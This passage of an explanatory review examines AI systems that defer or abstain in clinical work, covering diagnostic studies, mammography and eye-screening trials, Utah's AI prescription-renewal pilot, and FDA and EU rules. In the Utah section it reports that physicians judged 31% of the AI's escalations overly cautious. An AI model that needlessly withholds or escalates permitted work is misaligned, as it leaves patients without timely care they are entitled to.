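| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False-positive diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Seeing wrong predictions lowered clinicians' treatment accuracy by 12 points. Withholding those predictions recovered five points, and the remaining seven-point shortfall was not statistically significant. When the predictions were withheld, unnecessary treatments returned to the level without AI, but clinicians failed to give 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% without AI, a statistically significant increase. Jabbour and colleagues argue that in respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

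They suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have read "defers" as an implied "no", despite the statement they had ticked. They may also have given more weight to the conditions that still had a score, because those came to mind more easily. Suppose the tool gives pneumonia a score of 85 and defers on heart failure. A clinician might think pneumonia explains the breathlessness, prescribe antibiotics, and not give the diuretic the patient also needs.

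### How strong is the evidence?

Before collecting data, the researchers registered diagnostic accuracy, not treatment accuracy, as their primary outcome. Deferral worked as they had predicted on that outcome, with accuracy at 62% compared with 63% without AI. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but the increase was not significant. Tang and Chen cite the study as showing that clinicians told of an abstention miss more diagnoses and more treatments, which is a firmer claim than the revised results support. The diagnostic figures do fit the idea that clinicians took the abstention as an implicit "no", since they made fewer false positive diagnoses and missed more than they did without AI.

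A bigger problem is that every clinician did the cases without AI first, so anything that changed during the survey, such as tiredness or a growing reluctance to treat, would look like an effect of the AI. Missed treatments rose by almost the same amount in both groups, to 41% and 42%, as they would if there were a general drift. Some evidence against drift is that missed treatments fell slightly in both groups during the later cases for the conditions that the AI mostly got right, although the clinicians could see correct scores for those. A third group that did all nine cases without AI would have shown whether drift caused the rise.

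The comparison between the two randomised groups avoids this problem. It suggests that withholding wrong predictions reduced unnecessary treatments from 55% to 41% and made no difference to missed treatments. The paper gives significance tests only against the cases without AI, so it doesn't establish that 55% accuracy with deferral is better than 50% without deferral.

Small differences in the table also deserve caution because the figures come from separate statistical models. If clinicians gave treatment in 41% of cases that didn't need it and failed to give it in 42% of cases that did, their accuracy would be between 58% and 59%, but the paper's estimate is 55%.

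### A deferral rule that knew the answers

Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which incorrect predictions to withhold. They also withheld a few correct ones, so that about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. This was reasonable for a study of behaviour, because it separated the clinicians' reactions from the quality of the deferral rule. But no hospital has such a rule, and a real one would withhold far more correct predictions.

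In the study, withholding a wrong prediction raised treatment accuracy from 50% to 55%. When the AI was mostly right, seeing its predictions raised accuracy from 76% without AI to 81%, so withholding a correct prediction would lower accuracy by about five points. By this rough estimate, about half the predictions a rule withholds would need to be wrong for it to break even.

The invented model from earlier falls well short of this. Of its 300 least confident predictions, 60 were wrong and 240 were right. If the same effects applied, hiding all 300 from a clinician would prevent about 3 errors and cause about 12, a net increase of about nine. The diagnostic figures give the same net increase. This calculation applies when the AI advises a clinician who decides every case. It does not apply when the AI decides the cases it doesn't defer, because deferral is then meant to replace the model's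 decision with a better one.

The setting was artificial in other ways. The survey took about 20 minutes and the clinicians received a $50 gift card. With a real patient they might have been more careful, or they might have been busier and relied on the AI more.

### Did experience with AI protect clinicians?

Among the 181 clinicians who had not used decision-support tools before, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% with deferral. Among the 78 who had, missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37%, and treatment accuracy returned to 61%, its level without AI. The problem may fade as clinicians get used to deferral, but this comparison does not establish that it will.

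It would be premature to draw conclusions from this comparison, because the analysis was exploratory and the study was too small to compare the groups formally. Clinicians were also asked whether they had ever used "a clinical decision support tool", which could include software without any AI, and not whether they had encountered a system that defers. Those who answered yes were older and more likely to be male, and more likely to be physicians than nurse practitioners or physician assistants.

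However, longer medical training probably does not explain this. Physicians lost 10 points of treatment accuracy when they saw wrong predictions, and deferral recovered only 2 of them. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost 18 points, of which deferral recovered 13. Missed treatments rose by a similar amount in both groups.

Jabbour and colleagues propose formal training so that clinicians still consider the deferred conditions. Training may not be enough, however, as Tang and Chen cite a 2026 study by Qazi and colleagues in which biased or overconfident AI output lowered clinicians' accuracy even after a course in AI literacy.

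### Why deferral helped in a simpler task

An earlier experiment found that a deferral message improved people's decisions. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 members of the public to judge whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Their AI system normally deferred 1% of photographs and decided the rest alone. Each participant saw 80 deferred photographs, chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half.

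Each photograph came with one of four messages, with 20 photographs per message. The table shows how often people were right. The right-hand column is calculated from the published averages.

| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% | about 59% |

The message alone raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues think people concentrated harder because they took it as a sign that the photograph was difficult.

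Showing people the AI's prediction lowered their accuracy, even though the prediction was right half the time. When people saw only a prediction, a correct one raised their accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. This happened because photographs that were difficult for the AI tended to be difficult for people too. When the AI was right, most people already agreed with it, so its prediction changed few answers. When it was wrong, more people had the right answer and could be misled. People were also more easily swayed when they were unsure. The same pattern is likely with difficult scans, which is a reason to hide the AI's prediction on deferred cases.

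Several differences between the two experiments could explain why the message helped in one and seemed to do harm in the other:

- The Serengeti task had a single question. When the AI deferred, nothing else on the screen suggested an answer. In the respiratory study, the AI could defer on heart failure while still giving a score for pneumonia.
- Members of the public earning a flat £7 may have had attention to spare. Clinicians may already have been trying hard, and deferral did make them rate the cases as slightly more difficult without improving their decisions.
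- Bondi and colleagues had no condition without AI. Participants already knew about the AI when they saw photographs without a message, and may have looked at these less carefully because other photographs carried a warning. The 3.5 points measure the benefit of mentioning deferral, whereas Jabbour and colleagues compared deferral with having no AI at all.
- The Serengeti messages came in mixed order, so tiredness would have affected all four about equally.

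The results also conflict less than they first appear. Bondi and colleagues report overall accuracy and do not separate missed animals from false alarms, so a shift towards "no" could be hidden in their figures. The clinicians' overall diagnostic accuracy was no worse with deferral than without AI. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better with the deferral message, but two people are too few to show much.

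### A queue with an unusual mix of cases

A deferral rule also changes the mix of cases a clinician sees, which can affect decisions even if the message is clear. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which was present in 3.2% of the training films. When the methods deferred 10% of all films, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with pneumothorax. If 3.2% of a hospital's films showed the condition, roughly one in seven deferred films would show it.

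Pesenti and colleagues tested how people respond when most deferred cases belong to one class. They had 226 members of the public sort 150 deferred pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Some people got an even mix, while others got a set in which 90% of the pictures belonged to one class. Average accuracy was 75% with the even mix and about 65% with the uneven sets, whichever class was more common.

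Most of the errors were on the common class. People recognised 72% of smooth galaxies in the even mix, but 62% when nearly all the galaxies were smooth. They seem to have expected more balanced answers and grown suspicious after giving the same one many times in a row. In the lopsided queues, the longer the run of identical answers, the more likely people were to be wrong when they switched. Students make the same mistake in multiple-choice exams when the correct answer is "B" several times in a row.

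Radiologists are used to long runs of normal films, so they may not react in this way. The better-known problem is that trained staff miss more targets when targets are rare, as research cited by Pesenti and colleagues found in airport security and breast screening. A queue in which disease is more common could therefore help radiologists find it. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger in a hospital, but with either one, past decisions on an ordinary mix of films would not reliably predict decisions on deferred films.

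### Suppression in simulated emergency departments

In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) tested suppression without real clinicians. They used emergency-department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and from a hospital in Boston. One model predicted at triage which patients would die or need intensive care, and another predicted at discharge who would return within 30 days. An auditor model hid predictions that were likely to be wrong or uncertain.

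The clinicians' original decisions came from the records. The researchers used simple rules to simulate how clinicians would react to the AI. A simulated clinician always accepted warnings about certain patients, such as older people and those on many medicines, and accepted 20% of warnings about everyone else. The table shows the AUC in three of the tests, and its last column gives the range across three kinds of auditor.

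| | AI alone | Clinicians alone | All predictions shown | Some suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |
| Triage, Nashville | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |

At discharge, the clinicians were more accurate than the AI, and suppressing its predictions removed most or all of the harm from its bad advice. Even with suppression, the AI added little to what clinicians achieved without it, and in Boston they still did worse with it. At triage, the AI was more accurate, and suppression removed much of the benefit of showing its predictions. A hospital therefore needs to know whether the clinicians or the AI are more accurate on a task before it decides to hide any predictions.

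The simulation by Brown and colleagues could not have detected the missed treatments that Jabbour and colleagues report, because it assumed that clinicians change their minds only when the AI predicts that a patient is sicker than they thought. When a prediction was hidden, simulated clinicians kept their original decision and could not take the missing warning as reassurance. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how people interpret a missing alert. Users might start to ignore a tool that shows only some of its predictions, or they might learn that it hides its mistakes and trust the remaining alerts too much. Brown and colleagues propose a trial with three groups, in which clinicians see all predictions, some predictions or none.

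### Effects on the advice that remains

An experiment outside medicine gives some idea of how abstention affects trust in later advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. One group saw "No advice available" on two of the middle decisions, chosen at random, while the other always received advice. The researchers then measured how often people followed the AI's advice on the last two decisions.

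The 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest accepted 53% of the AI's advice after it had abstained, compared with 38% when it had always advised. The rest accepted slightly less after abstention (68% against 73%), but this difference could be due to chance. The effect varied with how skilled people thought they were, but not with their actual accuracy.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort. Confident people found it tiring to keep weighing the AI's view against their own, and abstention gave them a rest. Their analysis only partly supports this, because reduced effort accounts for about 2 percentage points of the 15-point difference.

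Clinicians often resemble the confident group, so a system that sometimes withholds its advice might keep their attention for longer. In the respiratory study, on cases where the deferral group still saw a prediction, treatment accuracy was 83% in that group and 81% in the group that saw every prediction. This difference is consistent with the idea but too small to mean much. Greater acceptance also helps only if the advice is good. The financial advice was always good, but a medical system will show some wrong predictions, and clinicians who trust it more will follow more of those too.

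### Designing the message

Researchers have tested only a few of the choices that a hospital would face in designing a deferral message.

| Design choice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Say that the AI deferred, or say nothing | Saying so raised accuracy by 3.5 points among the public (Bondi and colleagues) |
| Hide or show the AI's prediction on a deferred case | Showing it lowered accuracy by about 3 points among the public (Bondi and colleagues) |
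| Defer on some conditions and show scores for others | Clinicians missed more treatments than without AI (Jabbour and colleagues) |
| Hide predictions without telling the clinician | Simulation only (Brown and colleagues) |
| Ask for the clinician's decision first | Used in the finance experiment for both groups, so not compared |
| Warn that deferred cases are an unusual mix | Proposed by Pesenti and colleagues, not tested |

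None of these experiments compared wordings of the deferral message. "The model defers to you" does not explain why, and a clinician could take it to mean that the scan is blurred, that the evidence is balanced or that nothing is wrong. A message such as "Heart failure not assessed: please decide whether to treat" would at least make clear that the clinician still has to decide. Whether it would reduce missed treatments is unknown, but a trial could test this cheaply with the same written cases.

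Research on automation bias in general has the same gap. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that reviews mostly recommend remedies without assessing whether they work, though it notes that individual experiments have tested cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they can rely on the AI. In an RSNA article on mammography, the radiologist Thomas Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing a probability could backfire on a deferred case, because it reveals which answer the AI rated more likely.

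Asking clinicians to record a decision on all three conditions before they see the AI's output looks promising, because a deferral message can't influence that first decision. They could still change it afterwards, but the hospital would have both versions and could measure how often the message made decisions better or worse. However, clinicians must assess every case in full, so this suits an AI that gives advice rather than one meant to save reading time.

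When the AI decides some cases alone, a hospital could mix the deferred films into the ordinary worklist without marking them. Radiologists would then read them much as they read any other film, which is what the simulations assume. This works only if the worklist still contains enough other films. If the AI clears a large share of normal films, radiologists will notice that the mix has changed. The people overseeing the system would also need to know which films it had deferred.

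## What has deferral achieved in patient care?

Most of the evidence so far comes from archives, surveys and simulations, including the mammography tests of SA-ROC and CoDoC. A few systems have handled patients' cases as they arrived, in breast screening, eye screening, chest X-ray reporting and prescription renewal. In nearly all of these studies, someone else still assessed the cases the AI was confident about. This protected the patients and let researchers count the AI's misses, but it also means that hardly anyone has measured what happens when no one else assesses those cases.

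### Breast screening in Germany

In German breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The PRAIM study added AI to this process at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report on 461,818 women. The software, Vara MG, sorted their examinations into three groups:

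- It tagged 56.7% as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist.
- It set a safety net under the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspect area marked, and the radiologist could change the decision or keep it.
- It gave no opinion on the other 42%, which the radiologists read as usual.

The AI thus deferred about two examinations in five, and radiologists still decided the rest. They used the "normal" tag as a risk signal to save time, spending an average of 39 seconds on tagged examinations and 67 seconds on the others.

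Eisemann and colleagues compared women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI viewer with women for whom neither did. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

The safety net accounts for many of the extra cancers detected. In the AI group, the alert appeared for 2,233 examinations, and radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Some of the women whose alerts were rejected may have had cancer too, but only later follow-up can show how many.

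PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose a viewer for each examination, and some read the "normal" ones with AI and then switched to their old software for the rest. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the group read without AI. The claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls therefore depends on how well the statistical model corrected for which examinations radiologists chose to read with AI. Reassuringly, the same model estimated almost no effect when the researchers tested it on a placebo intervention.

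Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations tagged "normal", or one in about 5,800. The rate was 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group, where they could see the tag (20 of 154,891), and 2.3 per 10,000 in the control group, where they could not (25 of 107,164). Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may reduce false recalls through automation bias. The same bias could make radiologists overlook a cancer. With so few cases, the difference is at the edge of what chance would produce, and the switching between viewers could also have contributed.

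The study also simulates a fictitious scenario in which nobody reads the tagged examinations. Reading work falls by 56.7%, recalls are 15.0% lower than in the control group, and cancer detection is still 16.7% higher. The higher detection comes from the AI's help with the other examinations, because leaving the tagged ones unread can only reduce the number of cancers found. The simulation counts only cancers that screening found, so a tumour that both the AI and the radiologists missed does not count against the AI.

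### Clearing mammograms without a reader

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, came closer to real autonomy by making the AI's low-risk classification final. Two radiologists, with AI support, read the remaining third of the examinations. The trial enrolled 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024 and compared this strategy with ordinary double reading. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the strategy found about 15% more cancers and recalled about 15% more women.

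The trial was prospective, but no woman had to rely on the AI alone. According to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page from the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, every examination went through both strategies. This design is good for counting errors, because the ordinary readers would catch some of the cancers the AI cleared, but it also means the trial does not prove that screening is safe without readers. As in PRAIM, AI-supported reading found the extra cancers, and the results combine that benefit with any cancers missed in the examinations the AI cleared.

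The best evidence on cancers that screening missed comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a negative screening result and the next scheduled screening. Over two years, there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard double reading, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*.

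That is a 12% reduction, but the difference is roughly 82 cancers against 93, which could easily be due to chance. The trial gives good evidence that AI-supported screening did not miss many more cancers, which is what a non-inferiority trial is meant to test, but weaker evidence that it missed fewer. The trial did not test clearing mammograms without a radiologist, because one radiologist still read each low-risk mammogram and two read each high-risk one.

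Retrospective estimates of how much work AI could remove vary much more widely. *Screening Mammography and Artificial Intelligence* cites estimates that AI could correctly identify from 17% to 91% of normal mammograms. The percentage depends on where researchers set the threshold, so it means little unless they also report how many cancers fall below it.

### Eye screening: when the photograph is unreadable

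Autonomous AI has been in use for longer in screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease, without a specialist reading the photographs. If the photographs are too poor, the software reports insufficient quality instead of a result. This abstention becomes a deferral only if the clinic arranges for an eye specialist to examine the patient.

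The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, in 2018. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues reported its main trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018). The trial enrolled 900 people, of whom 852 had a usable reference diagnosis from expert photographs. The AI gave a result for 819 of those 852 (96.1%) and abstained on the other 33. The 819 were 91% of everyone enrolled.

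Among the 819, the AI detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The trial's main results, 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, differ slightly from the rates from these counts because the researchers corrected for how they recruited participants. The table shows the raw counts with the 33 abstentions counted as failures, assuming that disease was as common among those patients as among the rest.

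| | Abstentions left out | Abstentions counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 89.5% | 86.1% |
| Correct overall | 89.0% | 85.6% |

The assumption may be too optimistic, because cataracts and small pupils make eyes harder to photograph and are more common in older people, who have often had diabetes for longer. If all 33 had the disease, sensitivity would be 74.9%.

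An abstention does little harm if the patient then sees a specialist, but the trial measured the accuracy of the AI's answers, not whether patients saw a specialist.

The AI also gave a negative result to 25 people who had the disease, 4.3% of its 581 negative results. The researchers know this only because every participant also had expert photographs. In an ordinary clinic, the next chance to catch the mistake is usually the following year's screening.

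### Chest X-rays

Most public evidence on autonomous chest X-ray reporting comes from comparing the software's results with reports that radiologists wrote anyway. In the silent trial by Storey and colleagues, 0.25% of the films the software called normal had a clinically significant finding that it missed. Most of the missed lesions were subtle or overlapped other structures, so a hurried human reader might have missed some of them too.

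A British comparison of ChestLink with clinicians' reports gave similar results. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* reports that the software classified 9,821 films as normal with high confidence. Clinicians had reported abnormalities in 426 of these, and the researchers judged 15 of the abnormal cases clinically significant, or 0.15% of the films classified as normal. The study used the clinicians' reports as the standard of truth, so a tumour that both the software and the clinician missed would count as a correct "normal".

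A Danish study avoided this by having specialists recheck the films. It found that AI could report more than 20% of all chest X-rays in a hospital population with fewer clinically relevant errors than the existing reports, but the AI's mistakes were generally more serious than the radiologists'. In an RSNA press release, the lead researcher, Louis Plesner, called for a prospective test before hospitals adopt the method widely.

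Some British hospitals use this kind of software on current patients, but not autonomously. Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts*, studied an algorithm that scored X-rays requested by family doctors at two NHS trusts. Despite the title, the trusts used it as decision support. No outcomes appear to have been published for patients whose X-rays were reported by software alone, although ChestLink is certified for that use.

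The British trial LungIMPACT gives an idea of how long a missed cancer could delay diagnosis. It used AI to move suspicious X-rays up the queue, but radiologists still read every X-ray. Among 558 patients with lung cancer, the median time from X-ray to diagnosis was 44 days with AI and 46 without, so faster reading made no significant difference. The median was 38 days when both the AI and the radiologist had classified the X-ray as abnormal, and 177 days when both had classified it as normal, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*. A patient whom software wrongly clears might wait about as long, because nothing would prompt a doctor to look again until the symptoms got worse.

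### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions, under an agreement that suspends some state licensing rules. The programme covers 191 common drugs, including antidepressants, blood thinners and contraceptives, and excludes controlled substances. The AI cannot prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

The procedure appears in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label, and the system checks a national prescription database. The AI then asks about the drug's effects, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It passes the request to a physician if:

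- the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule;
- the patient's information is contradictory;
- the case falls outside the guidelines or is more complex than a preset limit;
- the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug;
- the patient asks for a human.

A pharmacist who has doubts about a renewal can also send it to a Doctronic physician. However, if the AI cannot match the patient to the prescription, it declines to help and gives an email address for technical support. This is abstention rather than deferral, and a patient running out of heart medicine would have to find another way to renew it.

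Human checking decreases over three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 they review every renewal after it has gone. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, which would be much weaker than the check in the agreement.

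After five months, the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time and otherwise wanted more information. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Out of every 100 requests, the first physician therefore questioned six or seven recommended renewals, and physicians judged about nine escalations overly cautious.

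Utah also published a higher agreement figure of 97%, which deserves less weight. A second physician reviewed only the cases the first had doubts about, and a renewal counted as appropriate if either approved it, so the second review could only raise the figure. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, they might have had no way to notice.

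In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension. It warned that patients who keep refilling a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that physicians were still reviewing every refill. This addresses the first phase well, but the board's concern applies mainly to the later phases.

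The state has since tightened the pilot. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether renewals should require access to the patient's existing health record. Slides from the State of Utah describe stronger requirements for records and continuity of care, an outside check of the reported data, and the removal of one drug from the list.

Nobody has yet published results for renewals the AI issued alone. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. At about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more of the cases it now escalates.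 The 91% would not apply to those renewals, because it describes only the cases the AI currently considers safe.

Physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions made by a second company, Legion, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The first target allows up to four disagreements, but with four the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 3.6%, so the larger second phase provides most of the evidence. Doctronic's agreement lists what to measure but sets no such targets.

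Utah is also testing AI that issues first prescriptions, not just renewals. Nolla Health started a pilot for acne creams in September 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Physicians approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the AI issues them, review those for the next 500 daily after it issues them, and then check a weekly sample. Nolla says clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's earlier recommendations, but the pilot runs until October 2027 and has no published results.

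### The cases nobody checks

Deferred cases get a second opinion, which usually reveals the AI's mistakes on them. The studies also arranged second opinions for cases the AI cleared, but in ordinary use those cases often would not get one.

| Use | Share the AI left to others | Who decides those cases | What revealed misses in the study | What would reveal them in autonomous use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
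| Breast screening, Germany | 42% gave no AI opinion | Two radiologists | Radiologists read every examination | Symptoms or the next screening |
| Breast screening, Spain | About a third | Two radiologists with AI support | Ordinary double reading in parallel | Symptoms or the next screening |
| Eye screening | 4% unreadable | An eye specialist, if the patient goes | Expert photographs of every participant | Next year's screening or loss of sight |
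| Chest X-rays, UK silent trial | 80% | A radiologist | The radiologist's own report | A later scan or worsening symptoms |
| Prescription renewals, Utah | 28% | A Doctronic physician | A physician reviewed every renewal | A pharmacist, a complaint or a sampled review |

The last column is unreliable because it depends on someone connecting a later illness with an earlier "normal" result. Doctronic must report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient whose kidneys slowly deteriorate on an unsuitable drug may never think to tell the company. There can therefore be few reported incidents either because the system is safe or because nobody has noticed the harm.

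Even a second reader finds only some of the missed cancers. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of AI in mammography, found that two of six studies counted only cancers detected at screening, while the other four also counted cancers that appeared within 12 or 24 months. Cancer rates were 0.64% to 0.71% in the two studies and 0.71% to 1.22% in the four with follow-up. Studies without follow-up leave out the cancers that human readers missed, so an AI that also missed them is scored as correct.

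If interval cancers are about as common in Germany as in the Swedish trial, nearly 800 would appear among the women in PRAIM within two years. If a quarter of those women had an examination tagged "normal", that would add about 200 cancers to the 45 already known. Not all would be AI errors, because many of the tumours would have been invisible or absent at screening. Eisemann and colleagues plan to study interval cancers after two to three years of follow-up.

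### Random audits

The most direct remedy is for clinicians to check a random sample of the cases the AI cleared. The hospital should mix these cases into the ordinary worklist unmarked, so that the AI's answer does not influence how clinicians read them.

Random audits work well for common errors but poorly for rare ones. If a screening programme had cleared PRAIM's 262,055 tagged examinations automatically and audited a random 5% of them, radiologists would have read about 13,100 mammograms and found about two cancers. If the AI missed three times as many cancers, they would expect to find about seven, but they could find four in either case. The audit would detect a serious breakdown, such as a new scanner that the software cannot handle, but not a moderate decline.

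A hospital can estimate the AI's misses more precisely from the same number of readings by auditing films near the threshold more often. Suppose the AI clears 10,000 X-rays, and radiologists check half of the 1,000 with the most suspicious scores and 2% of the other 9,000, or 680 films in total. Each miss they find in the first group represents two, and each miss in the second represents 50. If they find five in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is 10 misses. A single miss in the second group would raise it to 60. The method is therefore efficient if most errors are near the threshold, but the estimate is unstable if the AI also makes confident mistakes, as the liver-tumour model described earlier did.

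### Linking to later diagnoses

Cancer registries can reveal missed cancers that no audit would catch. A screening programme gives the registry a list of the women it screened, and the registry identifies those who later developed breast cancer. Radiologists then re-examine the original mammograms to judge whether the tumour was already visible. The programme also needs a comparison group, because interval cancers occur even when two people read each mammogram.

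Linking screening records to cancer registries suits breast cancer because screening programmes have records of everyone they invited and registries record nearly every case. Linkage is less complete for chest X-rays, because a registry will eventually show a missed lung cancer but not a missed pneumonia or a small collapsed lung. For prescription renewals, the nearest equivalent would be linking the AI's decisions to hospital admissions, emergency visits and blood tests. It would be hard to tell whether a renewal had caused any harm found this way, since people on long-term medicines often become ill for other reasons.

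Registries are also slow compared with the pace of software updates. During the 20 months of PRAIM, Vara updated its product ten times and the underlying AI models three times. By the time researchers know which cancers the early models missed, hospitals will be using later ones. One way around this is to keep the original mammograms of women with interval cancers and run each new version on them before it goes into use. This can show whether the new version would miss the same cancers, though not how it will affect radiologists or future patients.

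## What should regulators and hospitals require of a deferral rule?

Diseases that an AI misses in the cases it clears may go unnoticed for years, so a hospital has to decide what evidence it needs before it lets the software act alone. Existing rules on medical AI depend largely on whether a clinician checks the output. These rules don't fit a deferring system well, because a clinician decides the deferred cases and nobody checks the rest.

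### FDA rules

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance dated January 29, explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an ECG trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
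- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads X-rays or heart-monitor signals is a device because it fails the first condition. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients is also a device. Software that works from written records can qualify, but only if a clinician has time to check it. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device that FDA will oversee. FDA reasons that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently.

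The exemption cannot cover the part of a deferring system that acts alone, because no professional reviews the answer before it takes effect. It might cover software that only advises and sometimes withholds its advice. The FDA recommends that such software flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data to the clinician, which would often explain why the software abstained. The guidance is not binding and sets no limit on errors.

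Critics think the exemption is too generous. *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) argues that research has to keep up with deployment now that FDA has relaxed key requirements for decision support. Stanford Medicine (2025) points out that FDA's authority does not cover many decision-support systems.

For AI that does count as a device, FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on managing it throughout its life. The guidance was still a draft on September 13, 2026, according to *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026). MedTech Dive reports that FDA's device centre plans to finalize it.

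Manufacturers can also ask FDA to agree to future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the manufacturer need not file the usual supplement if a change to an approved device fits the plan and the device remains safe and effective. A deferral threshold is a good candidate for such a plan. Lowering it is a trivial change to the software, but it could double the number of cases that nobody reads. A plan that covers the threshold should state the highest coverage allowed and the evidence the manufacturer needs before each increase.

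### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, medical software counts as high-risk if it needs an outside body to assess it as a device. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, notes that most diagnostic AI needs this assessment. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

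These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Article 14 suits deferred cases better than cleared ones, because a radiologist can disregard the AI's marks on a deferred film but cannot reverse a normal report that no radiologist sees. For cleared films, the overseer has to monitor the system as a whole, by auditing it and tracking changes in coverage, and have the power to switch it off.

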